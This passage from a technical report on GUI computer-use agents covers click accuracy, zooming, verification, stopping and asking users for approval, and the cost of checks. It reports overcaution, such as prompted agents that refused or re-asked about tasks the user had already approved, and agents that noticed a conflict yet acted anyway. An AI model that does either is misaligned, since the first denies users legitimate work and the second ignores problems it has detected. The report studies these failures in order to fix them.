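| Missed | Found the target, then lost it | 37 |
| Missed | Never found it | 357 |

Zooming corrected about 36% of the misses and spoiled about 4% of the hits. If both rates stayed the same, zooming on every click would improve accuracy only for models whose first prediction was right less than about 89% of the time. The rates will differ between models and screens, so 89% is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the result for AdaZoom-GUI's model, which scored 0.943 on ScreenSpot-v2 and got worse when it always zoomed.

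As models improve, it becomes more important for developers to test whether zooming on every click still helps, because a crop has fewer misses to correct. GPT-5.4 scores almost 49 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro with a cropping tool than from a single look, but GPT-6 Astra misses only about one target in fourteen without any tools, according to OpenAI.

Zooming can fail when the target is outside the crop. In an example from Li and colleagues, the instruction is "delete file or folder", and the right button is in an open file window. The first prediction was so far off that ReGround cropped the wrong area and clicked the file tab of a code editor in the background. This is probably common with weaker models. Kumar and colleagues needed a circle with a radius of at least 833 pixels to contain 90% of the target centres on ScreenSpot-Pro. A 1,024-pixel square centred on the first click extends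 only 724 pixels from the click, even at its corners, so for those models it would leave out roughly a tenth of the targets or more. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DiMo-GUI can't recover from this kind of early error because it never goes back to a wider view.

Cropping can also remove the context that identifies the target. A file list may have an identical delete icon in every row, with the file's name at the far left. A tight crop around one icon shows the icon clearly but not which file it would delete. The model may then locate the icon's centre more accurately but choose the wrong icon more often.

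In other cases, the crop contains both the target and something that looks like it. Tang and colleagues show UI-Zoomer failing this way in dense layouts with several similar icons. In *BAMI* (2026), Borui Zhang, Bo Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of 50 misses by the model TianXi-Action-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. They hid random parts of each screenshot 300 times and mapped where the model's predictions fell. In 27 cases, similar regions or misleading wording had distracted the model. In ten, it had identified the target but clicked to one side of it, and in seven it didn't recognise the target at all. The other six fitted no category. The sample is small, but it suggests that a sharper image directly addresses only a minority of misses.

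### Choosing between candidates

*BAMI* masks the box that the model predicts first and runs the model again, so that it has to pick something else. This produces two or three candidates. A second model chooses one from a screenshot that shows them all. The software then crops around that choice and repeats the process once.

With GPT-5 as the second model, TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 51.9% to 57.8%. Zooming alone raised it to 55.2%, and choosing between candidates alone raised it to 54.3%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to make the choice did nearly as well as GPT-5, at 56.2%, so a developer could run the check without sending screenshots to an outside company.

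The instructions given to the second model also affected accuracy. A plain prompt reached 55.7%, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning reached 57.0%, and adding some general rules about interfaces brought it to 57.8%. One of those rules, to prefer interactive elements to plain text, makes sense for accuracy because most targets are interactive. But it has a safety drawback, since a wrong click on a button is more likely to have an effect than a wrong click on a label. The published results count only hits and misses, so they don't show whether the remaining misses became more harmful.

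The list of candidates may be more useful than the final choice for guarding high-stakes clicks. If the candidates for "show the details" are "Review details" and "Pay now", the list warns that the model could choose a payment button. Masking always forces the model to produce another candidate, even when the first was obviously right, so a dangerous button on the list is a reason to check further but not proof that the first candidate was wrong.

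### When both looks agree

A second prediction on the same button is stronger evidence that the first was correct when the model rarely repeats its misses. Suppose 60% of first predictions hit the target, and the second prediction agrees with 95% of those hits. If it also agrees with 40% of the misses, the first prediction is correct in 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.16), or 78%, of the cases where the two agree. If it agrees with only 10% of the misses, that figure rises to 93%.

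GUIZoom-Bench gives a rough range for how often UI-Venus-72B is right when it stays on the same element at every step. Its predictions hit the target at every step in 928 examples and missed at every step in 357. If the model stayed on the same wrong element in all 357, 72% of the clicks that never switched elements were hits. If it did so in half of them, the figure is 84%. The published results don't show where the misses landed, so they establish only that repeated agreement raises the hit rate from 61% to at least 72%. This evidence is useful but far too weak to justify clicking next to a button that deletes a mailbox.

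As with repeated sampling, agreement between the original and zoomed-in predictions is weak evidence that the target is correct, because both come from the same model. Zooming in can change the answer if an icon was too small to make out, but not if the model misunderstood what "Pay now" does.

The position of the crop can also produce agreement by itself. Most of these methods centre the crop on the first prediction, so a model that tends to click the middle of an image when it is unsure will repeat its first click. A developer can reduce this effect by shifting the crop to put the first click off-centre. ZoomClick avoids the problem because the quarters it compares have fixed positions, but it uses the closest of four predictions, which makes a chance match more likely.

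Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When the two predictions land on different buttons, the agent learns before clicking that at least one is wrong. It shouldn't automatically trust the second prediction, because zooming in sometimes replaces a correct prediction with a wrong one. If either button is high-stakes, the disagreement is a good reason not to click yet.

A confidence score for the second prediction could also help. On a 1,024-pixel crop, changing the hundreds digit of a coordinate on a 0-to-1,000 scale moves the click by about 102 pixels, compared with 384 on the full screen. PACE, the digit-based score, would therefore respond to smaller errors. But it would still miss cases where the target is outside the crop and the model gives high confidence to something inside it. The developer would also have to calibrate a new threshold on clicks that went through the same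 zoom steps.

### Marking the point and hovering over it

An agent can ask the model what is at the point it is about to click, instead of asking it to find the target again. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a critic, a model that reviews each action before the agent performs it. The software draws a red X on the screenshot at the proposed point. The critic is instructed to read the text or identify the icon directly under the centre of the X, then list the elements to the left, right, above and below. It compares these observations with the agent's description of its action, predicts what the click will change, and checks that prediction against the user's goal.

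This check suits neighbour hits particularly well. If the agent's stated action is to click "Review details" and the X is on "Pay now", the critic can detect the mismatch without having to locate "Review details". Naming what is under a mark is also a different task from outputting coordinates, so the critic may not repeat the grounding model's mistake. ScreenSeekeR is an encouraging precedent because GPT-4o was useful there for judging screen areas, even though it could barely give correct click coordinates.

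However, an X drawn over a 20-pixel icon may hide the details that distinguish "archive" from "delete". Giving the critic two enlarged crops, one with the mark and one without, would avoid this.

*Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) uses a drawn cursor in a similar way. Its system, GUI-Cursor, shows the model a screenshot with the cursor at the predicted position. The model either reports that the cursor's tip is on the target or gives new coordinates, in which case the software redraws the cursor and repeats the check. The model can thus correct its aim by comparing the cursor and the target in the same image. But the model also decides when to stop, so if it has chosen the wrong button, it will place the cursor on that button and report success.

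Hovering replaces the drawn cursor with the real pointer. This can make a program show the name of an unlabelled icon, highlight the element under the pointer or change the pointer's shape, and a new screenshot shows the agent the result. Zooming can't provide this evidence, because the evidence comes from the program that will receive the click. If the label "Delete forever" appears when the agent intends to archive a message, the click would be wrong, however confident the model was.

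The agent still has to read the screen's response to hovering correctly, and a lack of response doesn't show whether the pointer is on the target. Hovering can also open a menu that covers the target. The software should therefore compare the screen just before the click with the screen it checked, and start again if the area around the pointer has changed in any way other than the expected highlight or label.

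## Stopping or asking the user

If a second look at the screen doesn't settle where to click, the agent can stop and report the problem, ask which element the user means, or show the user the planned click and ask for approval. Each response helps with a different doubt. Asking "Shall I click Archive?" is useful if the user might not want the message archived, but it doesn't help if the agent would click in the wrong place.

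### Matching the response to the doubt

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian match three problems with responses for agents that call software tools. If a required detail is missing, such as which of two employees called Sarah should get a bonus, the agent asks only for that detail. If the agent can't confirm the current state, perhaps because a page is out of date, it runs one limited check and hands the case to a person if that fails. If the next step would commit the user to something they haven't approved, the agent prepares the step, describes exactly what will change and asks for approval.

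Clicks add another source of uncertainty because a click specifies only a position, whereas a tool call names its target, so a click may land on the wrong element. The table shows the scheme adapted to clicks.

| Doubt | Useful response | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The target may not be on the screen, or the instruction makes no sense | Stop and report what is missing | The target may exist on another page |
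| Several elements fit the instruction | Ask which one the user means | The click may miss the element the user picks |
| The user may not want the result | Describe the action and ask for approval | The click may miss the element the user approved |
| The click may land on the wrong element | Show the exact point, or let the user click | The user may not look closely |

When an agent can't find its target, it should tell the user what it looked for and what it found instead, such as "I can't find 'Review details' on this page. The only button is 'Pay now'." The user can then reply that the details are on another tab. If the agent reported only "task failed", the user would have to work out what went wrong.

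### How often agents stop when they should

Without special instructions, most agents hardly ever stop. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on phone screenshots from three existing datasets. They used AI models to rewrite workable instructions so that each contained one conflict, and two annotators checked the results. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as one to save a file by clicking the delete button. Others don't match the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue.

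The test set has 1,800 ordinary instructions, 822 that contradict themselves and 874 that don't fit the screen. On the last two groups, a model succeeds only if it ends the task and indicates the conflict. The table shows success rates for four of the models, with and without a prompt to check the instruction before acting. It also includes ConflictGuard, a method that Huang and colleagues developed for models with accessible internals.

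| Model | Method | Ordinary | Contradicts itself | Doesn't fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | None | 74.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | Prompt | 73.8% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | ConflictGuard | 71.4% | 44.2% | 66.6% |
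| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

Without the prompt, GPT-5 responded to about three quarters of the unworkable instructions with the same type of action the original instruction required, usually carrying on as if nothing were wrong. Some models mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway. Newer models may stop more reliably, but high accuracy on ordinary tasks doesn't show that they do, since GPT-5 also did well on those.

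The prompt helped GPT-5 a great deal, though the model still failed to stop correctly about half the time. The prompt hardly helped UI-Venus. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on interfaces may have made specialised models more likely to output an action.

ConflictGuard combines a prompt with a change to the model's hidden states. Huang and colleagues first ran each model on 600 pairs of workable and unworkable instructions. For each type of conflict, they extracted the direction, d, in which the hidden state typically moves when an instruction becomes unworkable. They also extracted a direction, v, that leads from clicking towards stopping. While the model works, the software compares its hidden state, h, with d and adjusts it if the two are similar enough:

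h′ = h + αv if cos(h, d) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Here θ is a threshold and α is the strength of the push. When Huang and colleagues applied the push to every instruction, without the condition, Qwen3-VL-8B's success on ordinary instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2% because the model stopped when it should have acted.

ConflictGuard raised the average rate of correct stops across five open models from 6.9% to 58.6%, so the models still failed to stop correctly on about 41% of the unworkable instructions. Success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. Needless stops probably caused much of the drop, but Huang and colleagues don't count them separately.

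Stopping is harder when the problem only appears partway through a task. In a small test with 50 unworkable tasks of this kind, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% by itself, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. These tasks are probably closer to real use, where an agent often has to open several pages before it can tell that a button doesn't exist.

### When instructions to be careful backfire

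Prompting a model to seek approval can prevent it from completing many more legitimate tasks than prompting it to look for contradictions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests included 24 simulated tasks in which the user had supplied every detail and explicitly approved the action. GPT-4o carried out 19 of them by default but only one when prompted to pause before risky actions. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from seven to two. The models treated the safety instruction as overriding the user's approval, so they kept asking for confirmation they already had.

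The same prompt did reduce the share of hazardous tasks that GPT-4o failed to block, from 47% to 17%. A developer who measured only those failures would have called the prompt a success, although it made the agent almost useless.

Moving the check out of the agent's prompt largely solved this. The software intercepted each tool call, checked that the required fields were present and had a separate model decide from the conversation whether the user had approved the action. That model didn't see the agent's reasoning. With this check, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 approved tasks, and only 10% of the hazardous ones went unblocked. With so few approved tasks, the exact rates are uncertain, but an increase from one to 22 is too large to be chance. These were tool calls in personnel and server administration, so the results don't measure how well such a check would handle a misplaced click.

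### Training an agent to stop

Developers can also train the agent itself. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Faithful-Agent, which is trained from Qwen3-VL-8B. The training data mix ordinary steps with "trap" steps, in which the relevant part of the screen is covered or altered, or the goal no longer fits. On a trap step, the correct response is to end the task or press Back or Home.

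The agent first learns to imitate correct responses. It then practises through reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the reference action and for acting consistently with its own reasoning. Success on trap steps rose from 13.9% to 80.2%, and success on ordinary steps rose from 60.4% to 65.6%. Hu and colleagues also report both kinds of stopping error, which few studies do:

| Stage | Missed stops | Needless stops |
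|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8% | 5.2% |
| After imitation | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The missed-stop rate is how often the agent failed to stop at trap steps where it should have ended the task, and the needless-stop rate is how often it stopped at ordinary steps. Imitation alone made the agent too cautious. The second training stage corrected this and further reduced missed stops.

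Stopping is awkward to teach through reinforcement learning because there is little room for partial success. As in HyperClick's training, the model writes eight answers, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. The size of the push depends on each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all eight answers stop correctly, or none does, every reward is the same and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the example. Hu and colleagues add two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, to each group before computing the mean. With eight perfect answers, the mean is then 0.9, so each answer counts as slightly better than average and training still reinforces it. The full method, which also rescales the standard deviation, raised success on trap steps from 78.3% to 80.2%. The training data mattered far more, as the agent reached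 only 16.8% when the data contained no trap steps.

At a needless-stop rate of 5.2% per step, an agent would stop needlessly at least once in about 41% of ten-step tasks if errors were independent. Most real steps don't call for a stop. If one step in 100 does, the agent will stop correctly about 0.9 times and needlessly about 5.1 times per 100 steps, so about 85% of its stops will be mistakes. Users may then learn to tell the agent to continue without checking why it stopped.

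The balance also worsened when Hu and colleagues trained the agent on one collection of phone tasks, AndroidControl, and tested it on another, AITZ. Success on trap steps rose from 7.5% to 76.7%, but success on ordinary steps fell from 53.3% to 35.1%. A developer would therefore have to measure both kinds of error again for each new set of applications.

Pressing Back isn't always a safe way to abstain. It can discard a half-written message or a completed form, and the user didn't request it. Near a payment button, it is safer for the agent to leave the screen as it is and report the problem.

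### Classifying the situation, then asking

In *VeriOS*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to ask the user questions when it encounters a problem. The agent classifies each screen as normal or as one of four problem situations: something has gone wrong in the environment, the next action is sensitive, information is missing, or several choices are possible. On a normal screen it acts. Otherwise it asks a question, reads the reply and then acts.

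The VeriOS benchmark has 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and the web, and about 60% of them show a problem. Annotators wrote the question the agent should ask and the user's reply. Existing agents classified 47% to 61% of the test screens correctly, compared with 80% for the 7-billion-parameter version of VeriOS and 75% for the 32-billion version.

If the agent mistakes a missing detail for a choice between options, it still asks a question, but if it mistakes a sensitive action for a normal one, it goes ahead without asking. Wu and colleagues count both as classification errors and don't separately report how often the agent failed to ask and how often it asked needlessly.

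After imitation training, the larger version chose the right action on 69% of the test screens, compared with 54% for the best existing model. Wu and colleagues report 73.8% after further reinforcement learning, but their results for the separate situations average only about 70.4% when weighted by the number of screens. The gain over existing models is therefore probably closer to 16 points than the 20 they report.

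Asking worked worst on screens where several choices were possible. Even the best version chose the right action on only 48% of them, compared with 94% for sensitive actions. So an agent that asks "Which of these two files should I delete?" could get a useful answer and still click the wrong icon.

### Scoring each step and handing over the weak ones

OS-Kairos (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asks for help when it gives its own step a low rating. To create training data, the researchers ran an existing phone agent on 1,000 instructions while GPT-4o, assisted by software that reads the screen layout, rated each proposed action from 1 to 5. They then trained OS-Kairos to output a rating with every action. By default, it hands over any step it rates below 4.

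On recorded tasks, OS-Kairos got 95.9% of steps right and completed 88.2% of tasks. The original agent completed 14.3%, and a version trained on the same tasks without the ratings completed 55.9%. However, these tests replaced every handed-over step with the correct answer. This assumes that the helper never makes a mistake, and it means that an agent that handed over every step would have scored 100%.

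A test of 50 tasks on real phones is more informative:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original agent alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, with GPT-4o as the helper | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, with a person as the helper | 70% |

Knowing when to ask helps little if the helper is weak. OS-Kairos completed only three more tasks than the original agent when GPT-4o was the helper, but 22 more when a person helped.

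The rate of missed handovers is harder to establish. OS-Kairos disagreed with GPT-4o's ratings about whether to hand over on 13.1% of the recorded steps. Cheng and colleagues define the two kinds of error, needless and missed handovers, once by scores and once in words, and the two definitions contradict each other. Under the definition by scores, the published rates imply that at least 11% of all steps were needless handovers and about 2% or fewer were missed ones. Under the definition in words, these figures are swapped. The definition by scores fits the other results better. Only 4.1% of steps ended up wrong, so if 11% had been missed handovers, more than half of those would have had to turn out right anyway.

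OS-Kairos also hasn't been tested as a safeguard against hitting a neighbouring button. Cheng and colleagues count a click as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's width from the reference point. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 151 pixels, enough to reach the next icon, so a click on "Delete" could count as correct when the target was "Archive".

### What a yes does not prevent

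Suppose the agent asks "Shall I click Archive?" and the user says yes. The user has approved archiving, but the pointer may still be on "Delete forever". With the earlier figures for these two buttons, the expected damage remains 20 minutes after the user's reply.

In one VeriOS example, the user replies that the agent should click "CLOSE", and the agent then outputs a new pair of coordinates. The reply doesn't make those coordinates more accurate, and the system forbids a second question about the same step. Having the user do the clicking avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues present it as an advantage of VeriOS that users don't have to operate the interface themselves. That is an advantage for an ordinary form, but a click by the user is probably worth the effort before a permanent deletion.

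If the agent is to make the click, the approval request should show where it will land. A suitable procedure would be:

1. The software converts the model's prediction to a position on the real screen and stores that position.
2. It takes a new screenshot and marks the stored position on an enlarged crop. If it marked the model's raw answer instead, a conversion error would stay hidden.
3. It names the element at that point, using the page's code or the label that appears when the pointer hovers there. If only a model's reading of the screenshot is available, the request says so.
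4. It shows this name next to the agent's intention, for example: "Intended button: Archive. Button at the marked point: Delete forever."
5. After the user approves, the software checks that the area hasn't changed and clicks the stored position without asking the model for a new one.

If the two names in step 4 differ, the software should block the click instead of asking the user. Asking is mainly useful when the software can't identify the element for certain, because the user can compare the picture with the name. The approval button should also describe the result, such as "Delete this message permanently", so that a user who reads only the button might still notice the mistake.

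Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly argue that a request should name the action and its key details, so that the user approves something concrete. Their scheme does not include a picture of the click point, and neither do the tests of VeriOS and OS-Kairos. A direct test would show people a series of requests with pictures that mark the click point, put the mark on the wrong button in a known share of them, and count how many wrong clicks people approve. The test should include small icons, because the mark may partly cover them.

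### What developers tell agents to confirm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes the rules for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used a web browser. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. Operator had to get the user's explicit confirmation before certain actions, including financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar entries. When buying shoes, for example, it had to ask before making the purchase, because the wrong pair would inconvenience the user.

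Both criteria depend on the consequences of the intended action, not on how likely the click is to miss. A rule based on them would require approval for an accurate click on "Pay now" but might allow an uncertain click on "Review details" right beside it. The rule is still valuable because it doesn't use a confidence score, which may be far too high.

OpenAI's developer documentation has a sample program where an agent fills in a visitor badge form. The program's confirmation step allows only the controls on that form and the name "Mira". Another sample, which looks up pickup details, stops if a safety check is pending. The documentation advises developers to add a human approval step there only if their application can handle it. In a third OpenAI sample, the agent may type one fixed note into a text editor, select all the text and save the file. The program refuses any other input.

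Short lists like these can stop some misclicks without any estimate of confidence. If the program checks the element that will receive the click, it will block a click outside the badge form. If it checks only the name of the control that the model meant to click, it can miss a click that lands on a different control, just as the question "Shall I click Archive?" can. A list also can't help if it includes both the intended button and a harmful neighbour, and few users want an agent that can fill in only one form.

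Users can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ask before actions that affect the system, such as running commands, according to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. They consider a single global setting too crude and want requests for approval to depend on the task. Users can read a command in full before approving it, but a click has no such text, so the software has to create a description of it.

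### Asking rarely or always

People tend to pay less attention to a request the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. This limits what approval can achieve. If the user notices a wrong click with probability v, the expected damage after asking is:

remaining damage = P(wrong click) × damage × (1 − v)

If a click has a 4% chance of causing a 500-minute loss, the expected loss is 20 minutes. A user who notices 95% of wrong clicks reduces that to one minute, and a user who notices half of them reduces it to ten. The tests of VeriOS and OS-Kairos don't measure v, the share of wrong clicks the user notices. Their recorded tasks assume a correct reply, and the phone test reports task success and step counts but not how often the person caught a wrong click.

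The main argument for asking users rarely is that a larger share of the requests they see will then involve a real problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks, 50 of them wrong, and 35 of the wrong ones are among the 100 clicks with the lowest confidence scores. If the agent asks only about those 100, about one request in three concerns a wrong click. If it asks about all 1,000, one in 20 does. If users notice 95% of the wrong clicks they are asked about in the first case but only 65% in the second, they catch about 33 either way. These figures are invented, but they show how asking ten times as often could bring no gain in safety.

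Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a 2025 study by Natali and colleagues, who found that deliberate interruptions at moments of real uncertainty kept automated behaviour closer to people's intentions than either full automation or full manual control. They also cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which warns that people who are no longer involved in a process lose the skill and attention they need to catch its errors.

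However, if the agent asks only when it is unsure, the user can't check the mistakes it is most confident about. In the example, the agent makes 15 wrong clicks without asking, which may be unacceptable for payments. A fixed rule to ask before every payment avoids this problem.

The rule is also less likely to cause habituation than a general policy of asking, since for most people an agent makes few payments compared with clicks. The request should show the amount and the recipient so the user can check them against what they wanted. A user who asked for one shirt may notice that the total is for two, but would learn little from "Do you want to continue?"

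On balance, an agent should always ask before a click that completes a payment, and elsewhere ask only when the chance of a harmful mistake justifies it. It shouldn't ask before steps that only open a payment page, because those requests would leave the user less attentive to the final one. The software should also apply the rule to whatever is under the pointer, not just to the control the agent intends to click.

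## What the extra steps cost

Checking a click can take model calls, time and the user's attention, and a check that uses little of one can use a lot of another. Ten predictions run in parallel may take little longer than one, but the developer pays for all ten. Asking the user requires no further prediction, but it stops the task until someone answers.

### Model calls per click

The table counts every call needed for one click, including the first prediction.

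| Check | Calls |
|---|---|
| Reading a score such as PACE from the first prediction | 1 |
| Asking the model whether its click is right | 2 |
| Predicting again on one crop | 2 |
| UI-Zoomer | 8, or 9 if it zooms in |
| SafeGround | 10 |
| Asking the user | 1, plus the user's time |

SafeGround takes 11 calls if the agent executes the ordinary greedy prediction and uses the ten samples only to score it.

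More calls don't always produce a better confidence score. Li, Wu and Meng tested a self-check that shows the model its own click, asks whether it is correct and reads the probability of that answer. This doubles the number of calls. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its AUROC was 0.435 for EvoCUA-8B, which is worse than guessing, and 0.760 and 0.736 for the other two main agents. PACE had a higher AUROC on all three without a second call. Having the model criticise its answer before stating its confidence did worse than the self-check on two of the three, with AUROCs between 0.404 and 0.547. Li, Wu and Meng suggest using PACE as a first filter and sampling repeatedly only for doubtful clicks.

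### Measured running times

Repeated cropping can be very slow. Tang and colleagues ran a model on the whole ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark in 35 minutes and 47 seconds. With DiMo-GUI's iterative cropping, the run took 6 hours and 43 minutes, about eleven times as long, and accuracy was 4.6 points lower.

UI-Zoomer's single crop adds much less overhead. On the same benchmark, using the crop on nearly every case raised the running time from about 5:50 to 10:20, presumably in minutes and seconds. It also lowered accuracy below that of the model without zooming.

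These times also suggest that repeated samples take less time than the number of calls implies. Tang and colleagues don't specify whether the 5:50 includes UI-Zoomer's eight samples. If it does, a single pass over the crops took 4:30, almost as long as eight predictions on the full screenshots. If it doesn't, eight samples and a crop took less than twice as long as one ordinary prediction. A likely reason is that the software can process the screenshot once and reuse the result for all eight samples, whereas a crop is a new image.

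Tang and colleagues used four NVIDIA RTX 4090D graphics cards. The times without zooming, 35:47 and 5:50, differ by a factor of six on the same benchmark. The two tests must therefore have used different models or settings, so DiMo-GUI's total can't be compared directly with UI-Zoomer's.

These figures don't measure the delay a user would notice. Dividing 5 minutes 50 seconds by 1,272 examples gives 0.28 seconds each, but a benchmark run can process many screenshots at once, while a user's agent handles one click at a time. Ten samples for that click can run in parallel, but seven successive crops have to run in order because each crop's position depends on the prediction before it.

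### Checks as a share of the whole task

Grounding, or finding the screen coordinates for an action, takes so little of the total time in agents with a separate grounding model that repeating it adds little delay. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two such agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of complete computer tasks. In both, a large model plans each step and a small one does the grounding. Grounding took 3.9% of Agent S2's time and 1.8% of GTA1's, while planning took 53% and 75%. Most of the rest went on reviewing results or choosing between plans.

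By those shares, one extra grounding call per click would make a task about 4% longer for Agent S2 and 2% longer for GTA1. Making ten calls instead of one would add about 35% for Agent S2 and 16% for GTA1 if the calls ran one after another. The extra calls would cost very little. GTA1's grounding calls cost $1.14 of the roughly $307 spent on all model calls, so making ten times as many would have added about $10.

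This doesn't carry over to an agent in which one large model both plans and outputs the click. Each new sample may repeat the compute-intensive reasoning as well as the coordinates. Calls to the planning model also take more compute as a task goes on, because the prompt contains the history of all earlier steps. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. The grounding model avoided this growth because it received only the current screenshot. A second look should likewise leave out the history and use only a crop and a short instruction.

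Missed clicks take time too, so a check can save more time than it takes, even when nothing dangerous is nearby. In one task, GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine. The planner correctly decided to click the list of search engines, but the grounding model kept clicking around the browser's tab bar. The agent gave up on that plan after 18 steps, which had taken 27 minutes and cost $8.47. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the plan was correct but the agent repeatedly clicked the wrong coordinates. A confidence score might not have flagged those clicks, but the software could have detected that the screen hadn't changed and tried a crop after the second attempt.

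A fixed delay is more noticeable with newer agents because they are much faster. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents on standardised cloud machines. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged 89.5 seconds on a set of 50 OSWorld tasks and scored 90.8%. A half-minute pause to ask the user a question would make such a task a third longer. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) average more than 250 agent steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Astra at high effort averaged 914 seconds on a set of *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, so the same pause would add only about 3%.

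Checks can slow an agent indirectly by breaking up batches of actions. Current agents often output several actions in one response, such as clicking a field, typing in it and pressing Enter. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action per response at a higher effort setting, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. An agent that rechecks the screen before every click would lose much of the benefit of batching. It could keep most of that benefit by interrupting a batch only before a high-stakes click.

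Extra computation sometimes shortens a task. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort but 268 at medium, because it wasted fewer steps on actions that didn't work. On the same tasks, the more capable Gemini 3.8 Flash took 127 seconds at low effort and 250 at medium, with no improvement in score. Checks on clicks probably also save time only when an agent misses often enough to make up for the time the checks add.

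### How often to ask the user

A user who checks an agent's work only at the end may have to search through every step for a mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the checkpoints that minimise the total time. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

P(error) = 1 − pⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.91 probability of being correct, the chance of at least one error is 68% over 12 steps but 31% over four. Frequent checkpoints take time to confirm, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo after an error. One method for placing checkpoints estimates the time needed for confirming, searching and redoing, then works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule.

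Zhou and colleagues tested it with 48 participants who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit depended on when the agent went wrong:

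| Position of the error | Change in total time |
|---|---|
| Early | −29% |
| Middle | −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |

The average saving would probably be smaller in real use, because the agent made an error in every trial included in this comparison. Based on the study's accuracy figures, about a third of real runs would contain no error, and in those the extra checkpoints would only add time. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would start approving requests without reading them.

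The schedule is also unsuitable for high-stakes clicks, because it counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. In a simulated 16-step task, it called for a user check after nearly every step when p was 0.70 or lower, but only once, at the end, when p was 0.99. That single check would save the most time for such an accurate agent, but it would come after the payment. Zhou and colleagues leave other kinds of harm, and mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, to future work. Until that work is done, developers could use such a schedule only for reversible steps and keep the fixed rule for payments.

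### When the screen changes during a check

Every check delays the click, and the screen can change before the agent clicks. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time from screenshot to click on ten OSWorld tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent. Without extra checks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. If the agent then waited half a minute for the user's approval, it would act on a screenshot that was, on average, more than 36 seconds old.

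Web pages often change within that time. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that pages which load in pieces, or contain components from other companies, routinely change slightly. A banner that loads late can push "Review details" down and leave "Pay now" under the stored click position. Even if the button stays in place, the price beside it can rise above the user's budget, or a one-time code can expire.

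The simplest remedy is to take a new screenshot just before the click and compare it with the one the agent checked. Xu's version compares a 160-pixel square around the click point and cancels the click if the similarity falls below 0.92, on a scale where identical images score 1. It also cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably, and it looks for new warning windows. These checks take less than a tenth of a second in total. Xu estimates that asking a model to recheck the screen would take about five seconds, during which the screen could change again.

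Comparing screenshots can cause needless delays. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The trials also ran on a quiet Linux desktop. On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, the 0.2% threshold is about the area of a 64-pixel square, so a small animated advertisement would probably cancel the click. A developer could exclude areas that are always moving, but should still compare the total and the recipient when the click makes a payment.

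Comparing pictures also can't detect a change that isn't visible. In 45 trials where a page changed invisibly, the software raised one alarm, which Xu attributes to unrelated browser animation. On a web page, looking up the element under the pointer again just before the click would catch some of these changes.

An agent can also take a new screenshot too soon. Agents typically wait two to three seconds between an action and the next screenshot, which gives the program time to respond. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this delay to a few hundredths of a second or less, one screenshot came just before a "Save As" window opened, and the agent didn't request another for 5.8 seconds. Average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. After hovering over a button or opening a menu, the software should therefore wait briefly before taking the screenshot it will rely on.

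If the screen has changed in a way that matters, the agent has to locate the target again. It also has to ask the user again if the details they approved have changed, since approval to pay $40 doesn't cover a new total of $55.

### A task with fifty clicks

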